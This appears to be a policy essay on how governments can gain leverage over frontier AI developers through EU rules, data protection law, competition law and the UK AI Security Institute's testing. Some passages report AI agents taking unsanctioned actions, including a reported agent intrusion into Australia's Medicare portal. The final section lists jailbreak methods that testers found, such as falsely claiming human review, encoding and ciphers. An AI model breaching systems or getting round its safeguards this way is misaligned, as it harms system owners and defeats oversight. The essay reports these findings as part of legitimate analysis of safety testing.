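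Schwab and colleagues set out the dispute over whether making market access conditional on safety works for AI. Christoph (2026) argues that it worked for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then saved nothing by keeping a laxer system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosure for others, because a second set of documents costs little compared with the model.

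Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the Code sets a worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model, and thinks EU rules could shape those models if Brussels specifies the rules early enough. An official then has to work out which terms a developer can confine to one market.

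| Safety term | Can the developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments for the regulator | Yes, by sending them only to the AI Office |
| Incident reports | Yes, by telling no other government |
| Filters on what users can ask or receive | Yes, by switching them on according to the user's location |
| Delay until tests are complete | Yes, by launching elsewhere first |
| Safety tuning of the model | At a cost, since it must test and maintain two versions |
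| Removal of dangerous material from training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protection of the weights against theft | No, because a thief can run a stolen copy anywhere |
| Secure test environments | No, because an escaped agent can reach systems in any country |
| A halt to training at a stated danger level | No, because every market depends on the same training run |

The paperwork argument applies only partly to published documents, since anyone in Canada or Japan can read what a developer publishes for Europe. A developer can easily confine a delay to one market, and Europeans have already had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos.

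The terms at the bottom of the table would do most for people outside Europe, and they mostly concern what happens before a model goes on sale. The research exemption may put that stage beyond the EU's direct reach. The Commission could partly get around this by making its demands when the developer wants to sell. For example, it could ask for evidence that the company trained and tested the model securely, and treat a failure to provide it as an inadequate risk assessment.

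### What other middle powers have

Governments outside the EU have plenty of AI policy but few ways to enforce it on developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited practices and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the EU placed a binding duty on a developer to have its model evaluated.

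Many of the binding rules that apply to AI were written for other purposes. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the bodies involved have mandates older than the technology. Duties tend to fall on banks, platforms and other firms that use a model, because existing regulators already supervise them. The prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so the authorities usually cannot act until somebody causes harm. Almost all the evaluation bodies identified lack the power to act on their results.

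The UK and Canada have no statute like the EU's. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. The UK instead relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with the companies. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. It can warn a developer and publish its findings, but unlike the Commission, it cannot keep a model off the market or make the developer fix the problem.

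A smaller country could make use of the reporting that the EU already requires. If the UK required developers to send it the same incident reports they already send to the EU's AI Office, the cost to a developer, *c*, would be close to zero, so even a modest fine or a small market should be enough to secure them. The UK would gain the reports and the power to punish false ones in its own courts.

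### When the harm happens at home

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government responded by planning tougher measures on AI, as the headline indicates.

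Australia has a smaller market than the EU, but this kind of leverage doesn't depend on how much a company sells. If an AI agent breaks into a computer in a country where its developer has no customers, the state can still investigate as the victim of an intrusion on its territory, regardless of when the model went on sale. Criminal charges could still be difficult, because hacking laws usually require that somebody meant to gain access or knew that it was unauthorised. A prosecutor may struggle to show this when an agent acted against its developer's wishes.

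The incident also makes threats more believable. Before it, an Australian minister who threatened to restrict OpenAI might have backed down with little political damage. Afterwards, voters expect some response, so backing down is more damaging and the company has reason to raise its estimate of *p*. This effect will probably fade once the story leaves the news, so officials who want to use such a moment need to have draft terms ready beforehand.

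Australia went about three months without knowing that an agent had entered a government system. This suggests that those terms should require a developer to tell the affected government within, say, 72 hours of discovering a breach, or pay a fine. A developer could limit that promise to Australia, but if Australia also secured better containment of agents during tests, other countries would benefit too, because the developer cannot know in advance whose systems an escaped agent will reach.

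## Using data protection law against AI training practices

Sixteen months before the AI Act came into force, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country. The regulator used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since 2018 and does not mention artificial intelligence.

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person. Training almost always involves such data, because developers use vast amounts of text and images from the web, containing names, faces and opinions. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with the AI Act's 3 percent for developers of general-purpose models. Article 58 also lets a regulator order a company to limit or stop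 its processing without fining it first.

Such an order avoids the usual problem of making a threat credible, because a privacy regulator can impose the ban first and then offer to lift it. The regulator also runs no hospitals or ministries that would be disrupted by losing the service. Suppose a company earns €5 million a month in Italy, and the changes the regulator wants would cost €2 million (both figures are invented). The company should make the changes if doing so would end the ban even two weeks sooner.

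### Finding the regulator that can act

Jurisdiction depends on whether and where a company is established in Europe, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). If the company has no establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), every national authority can act to protect people on its own territory. Once it has a recognised main establishment, that country's authority leads on cross-border cases. This "one-stop shop" means companies don't have to deal with thirty regulators at once.

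Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland (PPC Land, 2026), so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on their cases. OpenAI joined them in February 2024. Other national authorities can object to the DPC's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, settles the dispute. In 2021 the Board made the DPC raise a planned fine on WhatsApp, which ended up at €225 million.

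If officials in Spain wanted to stop a training practice, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Spain's data protection authority checks whether the company has a recognised establishment in Europe. If it has none, the authority can order it to stop processing the data of people in Spain.
2. If Ireland leads, the Spanish authority sends its evidence to Dublin and asks the DPC to act.
3. If people in Spain urgently need protection in the meantime, the Spanish authority can use Article 66 to impose provisional measures at home for up to three months.
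4. In Dublin, the DPC can negotiate with the company or open an inquiry. In urgent cases it can also ask the Irish High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing, under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018.

A minister can't order these independent authorities to do any of this, but a government can give them evidence and fund enough staff to use it.

### When training is lawful

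Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Developers can't realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears on the web, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

A company that wants to train a chatbot on public social media posts has a lawful interest in building one, but it must show that it couldn't do so with less personal data. Its interest is then weighed against those of users, based on factors such as whether they would expect this use, whether the posts include children's, and how easily people can object. Clear notices and opt-outs tip the balance in the company's favour, which helps explain why regulators so often obtain them.

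In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, depending on the case, but said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer must show that anyone trying to extract personal data from the model would be very unlikely to succeed. If the training was unlawful, using the model may be unlawful too, and a regulator could in some cases order the developer to delete the model.

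If a regulator ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer could lose an entire training run, a far greater loss than most fines. But regulators have reached so few final decisions about AI that developers have reason to consider such an order unlikely.

### Italy and OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its emergency order. On 11 April it suspended the order and set conditions for ChatGPT's return. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

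The fine took much longer and was overturned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis and failed to report the March breach. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It ruled that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment.

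The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could still appeal to the country's highest court when PPC Land (2026) covered the ruling in June. Other authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, argue that the ruling may leave no authority able to punish OpenAI's conduct at the launch. Italy has lost its power over the case, and Ireland may never have had power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. They warn that DeepSeek, which a dozen authorities are investigating separately, could end all the cases by opening a European office just before the first fine.

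This is a serious gap, though the ruling comes from a single judge at first instance. It also weakens the power to fine more than the power to issue emergency orders. Italy was entitled to issue its March 2023 order stopping ChatGPT because OpenAI then had no recognised European establishment, and that order produced the changes.

### Ireland's negotiated settlements

Ireland has mostly obtained changes through negotiation. In June 2024 its Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. By the time Meta began training in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, a better way to object, removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum says the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first proposal. Meta could still use the posts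 of everyone who didn't object, and a German court in Cologne refused to stop the training that same month.

X was less cooperative. Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) reports that X had opted users in by default to having its Grok chatbot trained on their posts. The DPC applied urgently to the High Court, the first time any lead authority had taken such a step. On 8 August 2024 X agreed to stop training on European users' public posts from the period between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). It made that promise permanent on 4 September, and the court closed the case.

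The parties settled after about four weeks in court, but X's promise covered only twelve weeks of posts, and no judge decided whether X could train on later ones. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into Grok's training on public posts.

In November 2026 the DPC acted against X again, this time over training on information that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about third parties. X suspended this use of the data at the DPC's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

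Several other companies have promised not to train on private messages that their agents can read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026). The DPC considers such training illegal, so on paper the promise only repeats an existing duty, but it has value because the companies had planned to train on the messages. The DPC hasn't named the companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they comply.

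### When a company stays away

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, within days of asking the company how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The ban was still keeping the service off the Italian market in March 2026, but it hadn't got DeepSeek to change anything.

OpenAI had a reason to comply because it wanted Italian customers and a future in Europe. DeepSeek apparently had much less to lose. It also publishes its models' weights, so Italians can still run the models themselves or use them through another company.

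### Privacy terms and safety terms

| What changed | Company | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices | OpenAI, Meta | People's knowledge of how companies use their data |
| Ways to opt out of training | OpenAI, Meta | Control over personal data |
| Age checks | OpenAI | Children's data, and children themselves to some extent |
| Removal of identifying details and filtering of outputs | Meta | People whose details a model might reveal |
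| No training on a set of public posts | X | Users who hadn't agreed |
| No training on private messages | Several unnamed companies | Users and the people who write to them |

These are all privacy terms. Age checks and output filters come closest to safety terms, but none of the companies agreed to test for dangerous capabilities, protect its model weights from theft or hold back a model that failed a test.

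Grok's image scandal shows where privacy and safety overlap. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could get Grok to undress people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. A fake image of a real person is personal data about that person, so a privacy regulator can ask why the model could make it. The DPC opened an inquiry in February 2026 that covers whether X built in protections and assessed the risks beforehand. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

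### Whether the method could reach testing and security

The GDPR's impact assessments look like the most promising route to testing. Under Article 35, a company must assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the company concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator first. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. Testers usually get less time under voluntary arrangements.

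Regulators have already used these assessments to influence a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of its Bard chatbot after the DPC said it hadn't seen an impact assessment. Google released Bard there about a month later. In July 2026 Italy fined the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, partly because it had prepared its assessment late. The fine was only €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, which is too small to worry a large developer much.

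However, the company decides whether a high risk remains, and the risk has to come from its use of personal data. A model that explains how to make a dangerous virus is a threat whether or not it was trained on personal data. A privacy regulator could ask whether the model leaks medical records, but it would struggle to justify a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme through which the DPC also reviews AI products before launch. Companies that join get advice while they can still change the design. A government could have its AI testers work alongside the privacy staff, though companies might stop volunteering if the review became much broader.

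Security duties could go further, because Article 32 requires companies to protect personal data with security that matches the risk. By the Board's reasoning, a model's weights contain personal data if someone could extract that data from the model. A regulator could then require the developer to guard the weights against theft, which would be a safety measure that helps people everywhere. But the required level of security would depend on the potential harm to people's privacy, which may be far smaller than the harm a stolen model could do. A developer could also avoid the duty by showing that nobody can realistically extract the data.

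Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR has no general exemption for research and testing before a product goes on sale. If an AI agent escaped from a test and copied Europeans' personal data, a privacy regulator might be able to investigate how the developer had contained it, without first deciding whether the model was on the market. The developer could argue that a test in California has nothing to do with its European business, and it isn't clear who would win.

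### Why the leverage fades

Regulators have the most leverage over a company when neither side knows what the law allows. Meta's settlement has made the law clearer, so another developer can copy Meta's notices, objection form and filters and be fairly confident that regulators won't stop it. This is good for users, but it leaves regulators with less to threaten developers with. Regulators also can't easily undo training that has already happened.

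Companies can also respond by delaying or withholding products in Europe. Google launched Bard in the EU almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that could handle images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. These responses do not help people outside Europe, and several of the DPC's settlements cover only European users' data.

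Fines are a weak backup. Companies are contesting, or courts have annulled, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced since 2018, according to PPC Land. The privacy group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of its fines on large companies. Stop orders can also face setbacks. The DPC is reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers to China after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

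Countries outside the EU can act without waiting for Ireland's data protection regulator. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent from the start. OpenAI couldn't move that case to another country by opening an office there. But Canada is a much smaller market than the EU, so OpenAI would lose less by leaving.

### The digital omnibus

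The EU may soon settle the question of training in the developers' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on data protection is not yet law, although the part that postpones some AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus. Its text would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), rejecting a change that would have weakened regulators further.

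The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The privacy group noyb calls the Council's plan "digital expropriation" in its statement *AI* (2026).

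Many developers already rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for AI training, so the new article might not change what they do. It would limit what regulators can threaten, because they could no longer argue that this basis is unavailable for training. They could still argue that a particular company took more data than it needed or gave people too little chance to object, because those tests are part of legitimate interests.

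Developers highly value legal certainty about training, and the EU hasn't given it to them yet. Members of the European Parliament who want a safety commitment from developers could make it a condition of relying on the new article. For example, the article could apply only to developers that protect their model weights against theft and let an outside body check that they do. If the article becomes law without such a condition, the EU will have little left to offer developers on this point.

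## Using competition law against AI partnerships

Training costs so much that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money and computing power from large cloud companies that also sell their own AI products. This exposes the developers to competition law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has studied these deals closely. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, whose revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion. For years Microsoft was also OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. The CMA found that this arrangement gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's work with some customers who used rival clouds.

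A regulator can challenge an AI partnership in two ways. Under merger control, it can block a deal that gives one company enough influence over another, or set conditions on it. Under the rules on abuse of dominance, it can act against a company that uses great market power to shut out competitors. In the EU and the UK, fines for abuse can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, well above the maximum fines under the AI Act and the GDPR.

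### When a partnership counts as a merger

A regulator can review a deal only if the investor gains enough influence and the deal is large enough.

| Authority | Influence required | Main size tests |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Material influence: the ability to affect the target's commercial policy | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million; or the two sides together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK, the deal increases that share, and one side's UK turnover exceeds £10 million |
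| EU | Decisive influence: lasting control over strategy | Combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion, and at least two companies each exceed €250 million in the EU |
| Germany | Competitively significant influence, which can fall short of control | The deal is worth more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany; the companies must also meet turnover tests |

Since January 2025 the UK has had a further merger test for very large companies. It applies if one company in a deal has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some link to the UK. The two companies don't need to sell the same thing, so the test could cover a cloud company that buys a stake in an AI developer.

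The EU's influence test is the hardest to meet. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. Germany created its transaction-value test for expensive start-ups that earn little, but the test doesn't cover those that do too little business in Germany. For this reason, the German authority couldn't review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a small American developer, even though it decided in 2024 that the deal was a merger.

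Seven EU countries asked the Commission to examine the Inflection deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that countries can't refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. A member state that wants a say over such deals therefore needs a national law that lets it call in small ones for review.

### Applying the UK test to Google and Anthropic

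The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows how the UK test works. Google had bought shares in Anthropic, lent it money, supplied it with computing power and sold its models through Google's cloud.

1. Did Google gain material influence through its shares? The shares carried no votes and Google had no seat on the board. It did have a right to be consulted on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.
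2. Did Google gain it as a supplier? Anthropic got most of its computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed frequent contact with Google, but mostly about technical matters. The CMA concluded that Google lacked material influence, which ended the case.
3. Was Anthropic large enough? Its UK turnover was below £70 million, the threshold at the time. The 25 percent test might have worked, since both companies had leading models, but the CMA didn't need to decide.
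4. Was the CMA in time? For a completed deal, it has four months from the deal or from notice of the material facts, whichever is later, to refer the case for an in-depth investigation.

Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that it would probably meet the turnover test today, but the same partnership would still fail at the first two steps. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA focused on the fact that the supply and distribution agreements were non-exclusive. A developer can therefore keep its partnerships out of UK merger control by using more than one supplier and giving investors no voting rights.

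### The other UK reviews

| Partnership | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Merger, cleared in September 2024 | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No power to review, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the combined market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | No power to review, November 2024 | Google lacked material influence |
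| Microsoft and OpenAI | No power to review, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not moved up to control |

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* left open whether Amazon's $4 billion investment gave it material influence over Anthropic, because the deal failed the size tests for merger review. The CMA also found in 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for review.

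The Inflection case extended the CMA's reach. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treated this as a merger and said that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough by itself to count as one. The CMA also included ChatGPT in Microsoft's activities, which took the combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25 percent. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors could easily copy Pi's features.

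The OpenAI case came closest to bringing a frontier developer's partnership under merger control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff, and he returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. It eventually decided that Microsoft had been influential but had not driven these events. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign.

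Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, but by 2023 it was too late to review the original deal. The CMA hadn't thought the deal worth investigating in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. This is a serious weakness of competition law as a source of leverage, because a cloud company often gains influence while a developer is too small to attract attention, and the deadline for review has passed by the time the developer matters. An official who wants the CMA to act should look for new investments in young companies and for changes to old partnerships that increase the investor's control.

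In January 2025, while the CMA was investigating the partnership, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, which let OpenAI obtain more computing power elsewhere. The CMA relied partly on this change when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The investigation gave both companies a reason to loosen their ties, but they might well have done so anyway, because OpenAI needed more computing power than it was getting.

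### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Regulators have obtained more through the rules on abuse of dominance. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left only Meta AI. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and it widened the case to cover the new terms. On 24 December, it ordered Meta to suspend them during the investigation because it thought the harm to competition might be irreversible (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025).

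The European Commission opened its own case that December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. The Commission gave Meta five working days from 9 June to restore free access, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Italy had closed its case the day before because the Commission's case now covered Italy too, as Armellini (2026) reports in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*.

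*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order can last until June 2029. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of yearly turnover and charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On revenue of about $200 billion, the daily charge could reach roughly $27 million. The threat is credible because Europeans would not lose WhatsApp if the Commission imposed these penalties.

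The EU's General Court could still suspend or annul the order, which Meta challenged in August, as Ferrari and Hirst (2026) report in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. In 2001 the court's president suspended an earlier interim order, against the data company IMS Health, within months of its issue.

The order helps OpenAI as well as small companies. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) named ChatGPT, Luzia and Poke among the assistants that people had used on WhatsApp. Meta complained that some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid service for free. OpenAI didn't have to promise anything in return for access, and the Commission couldn't have made access conditional on safety tests, because the case was about Meta's treatment of its competitors.

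The UK's digital markets law, in force since January 2025, lets the CMA give a large technology company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for its conduct. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025, covering the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their material out of those summaries. The law allows rules that help users understand a service, so the CMA might be able to require clearer information about errors in AI answers. A requirement to test Gemini for its ability to help make weapons would be much harder to justify.

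### What a regulator can lawfully ask for

The CMA can accept promises from companies instead of starting an in-depth merger investigation, but the promises must address the loss of competition. So it can't clear a cloud company's investment in return for the developer letting the AI Security Institute test its models. A court could overturn such a bargain, even if both companies agreed to it.

British ministers have one way around this. They can intervene in a merger on specified public interest grounds, and they can add new grounds with Parliament's approval, as they did for financial stability in 2008, when Lloyds took over the bank HBOS, and for public health emergencies in 2020. If they added AI safety, a minister could make a merger conditional on safety terms. But the deal would still have to count as a merger, and most of the partnerships above did not.

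Without a new legal ground for intervention, competition law can help with safety only indirectly. It can keep several suppliers available, which improves a government's outside option. Competition law may also protect a developer from a backer that wants a product released early, but a freer developer may build faster. When Microsoft loosened its exclusivity arrangement with OpenAI, OpenAI was able to pursue Stargate, a plan to invest an initial $100 billion in computing infrastructure.

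A regulator can also protect access to models. The CMA worried that Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models from competing cloud and software companies, and an abuse case could force a dominant developer to supply its competitors. The regulator would first have to prove dominance, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. Punishing a developer that refused foreign customers on its own government's orders would be harder still.

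Gathering information is the most dependable use of these powers, because the CMA can demand internal documents before it has proved anything. It learned of Google's special rights in Anthropic only while investigating Amazon, about eighteen months after Google first obtained them. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later described Microsoft's hold over critical inputs. Similar documents could show whether an investor had pressed a developer to shorten its safety tests. However, UK law restricts what the CMA can pass on, and the AI Security Institute would probably need the company's consent to see them.

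### Does more competition speed up a race?

Some people worry that a regulator that protects competition will make AI less safe, because a developer that pauses for tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. If each competitor has a 20 percent chance of releasing a better model while a developer spends a month testing, the developer's chance of being overtaken rises from 20 percent with one competitor to 59 percent with four acting independently.

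This is a good reason not to treat more competitors as a safety measure, but a weaker reason to approve partnerships, because a partnership can also speed up the race. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment paid for computing power that OpenAI might not otherwise have had, so blocking the investment could have slowed OpenAI down. A market with only two or three developers would also leave governments with less choice, and those developers could still race each other.

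Developers could reduce the pressure by all agreeing to the same testing period, but competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking cartel law. A regulator could reduce that risk. In 2023 the CMA published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors. It invited companies to discuss their plans with it and said it would not fine them over any it had not objected to. It could do the same for safety agreements, provided that the benefits to consumers outweighed the lost competition. A fixed testing period would be easier to defend than an open-ended halt, which might also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

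### How political direction weakens the threat

The CMA decides its cases independently, but ministers appoint its chair and set out their priorities in a "strategic steer". In January 2025 the government replaced the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, because it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In a new steer that May, the government told the CMA to support growth and investment and to avoid duplicating other authorities' work in global markets, where almost all frontier AI partnerships operate. The government also promised to consult on making the material influence and share-of-supply tests more predictable, which could reduce the discretion that let the CMA examine these deals.

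The CMA decided the Microsoft and OpenAI case six weeks after Bokkerink's removal. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics thought government pressure might have influenced the decision. The CMA formally opened the inquiry on 4 March and closed it the next day, but it had been gathering evidence for fifteen months. It had also let Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic go ahead while Bokkerink was still chair, so the outcome doesn't prove that ministers interfered. However, the CMA said there was no "bright line" between influence and control, and political pressure is most likely to matter in a close case like this one.

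The CMA's bargaining leverage depends more on whether companies believe it will act than on what happened inside it. Suppose that unwinding a partnership would cost a developer £2 billion. If the developer sees a 5 percent chance of that happening, the threat is worth £100 million. If the removal of the CMA's chair lowers that estimate to 1 percent, the threat is worth £20 million, although the law hasn't changed. The European Commission also faces political pressure, including from Washington, which objects to European digital rules. But the Commission's recent order against Meta gives companies a reason to take its threats seriously, whereas none of the CMA's reviews of AI partnerships has led to a remedy.

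## Trading testing expertise for access to models

The UK has obtained more from frontier developers by helping than by threatening them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and developers give it early access because they can use its findings.

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. But AISI is still tiny by the industry's standards, since the five biggest American technology investors together spend as much as its yearly budget in about an hour.

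### What each side gets

The developer gets testers who are good at breaking safeguards and have knowledge it can't easily hire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Any engineer can check whether a model will explain how to grow a virus, but someone who has seen classified work on biological weapons also knows which steps amateurs usually fail at, and so which answers matter.

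The developer also gets an assessment from AISI that outsiders may believe. When Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, sceptics could suspect a sales pitch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that some developers' warnings about their own models are part of publicity campaigns that help them raise money. AISI has less reason to exaggerate because it doesn't sell models.

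In return, the UK learns what a model can do before criminals can use it, and has a chance to get weaknesses fixed.

### From request to report

No law sets the procedure, but a test of an unreleased model runs roughly like this:

1. AISI and the developer agree on the version to test, the dangers to look for and the safeguards to switch off.
2. The developer sets up the access and hands over any internal documents the testers need.
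3. The testers attack the safeguards, or give the model tasks that measure its abilities.
4. AISI reports weaknesses privately, the developer tries to fix them, and the testers attack again.
5. AISI informs ministers and sometimes publishes a summary.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several rounds of attack and repair between May and August 2025. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

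How much testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Kind of access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Public interface | Attack the model as a customer could, until the company bans the account |
| Safeguards removed | Measure what the model could do for someone who got past its filters |
| Output of the company's monitoring systems | See how close an attack came to detection, then improve it |
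| Internal documents | Compare what the company means to block with what it actually blocks |
| Weights and source code | Run and alter the model without the developer's help |

Testers need a version without safeguards because, when a protected model refuses to help with a weapon, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave AISI such versions, along with monitoring output and internal documents. Neither company lists weights or source code among what it shared, whereas the European Commission can demand both.

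### Weaknesses found and fixed

Much of this work involves jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on almost any harmful request. Anthropic had AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack the filters meant to stop jailbreaks.

| Weakness | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material got it past the filter | Anthropic | Patched |
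| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection | Anthropic | Restructured its safeguards |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Anthropic | Improved detection |
| An automated system built a universal jailbreak from a weaker one | Anthropic | Still working on it in September 2025 |
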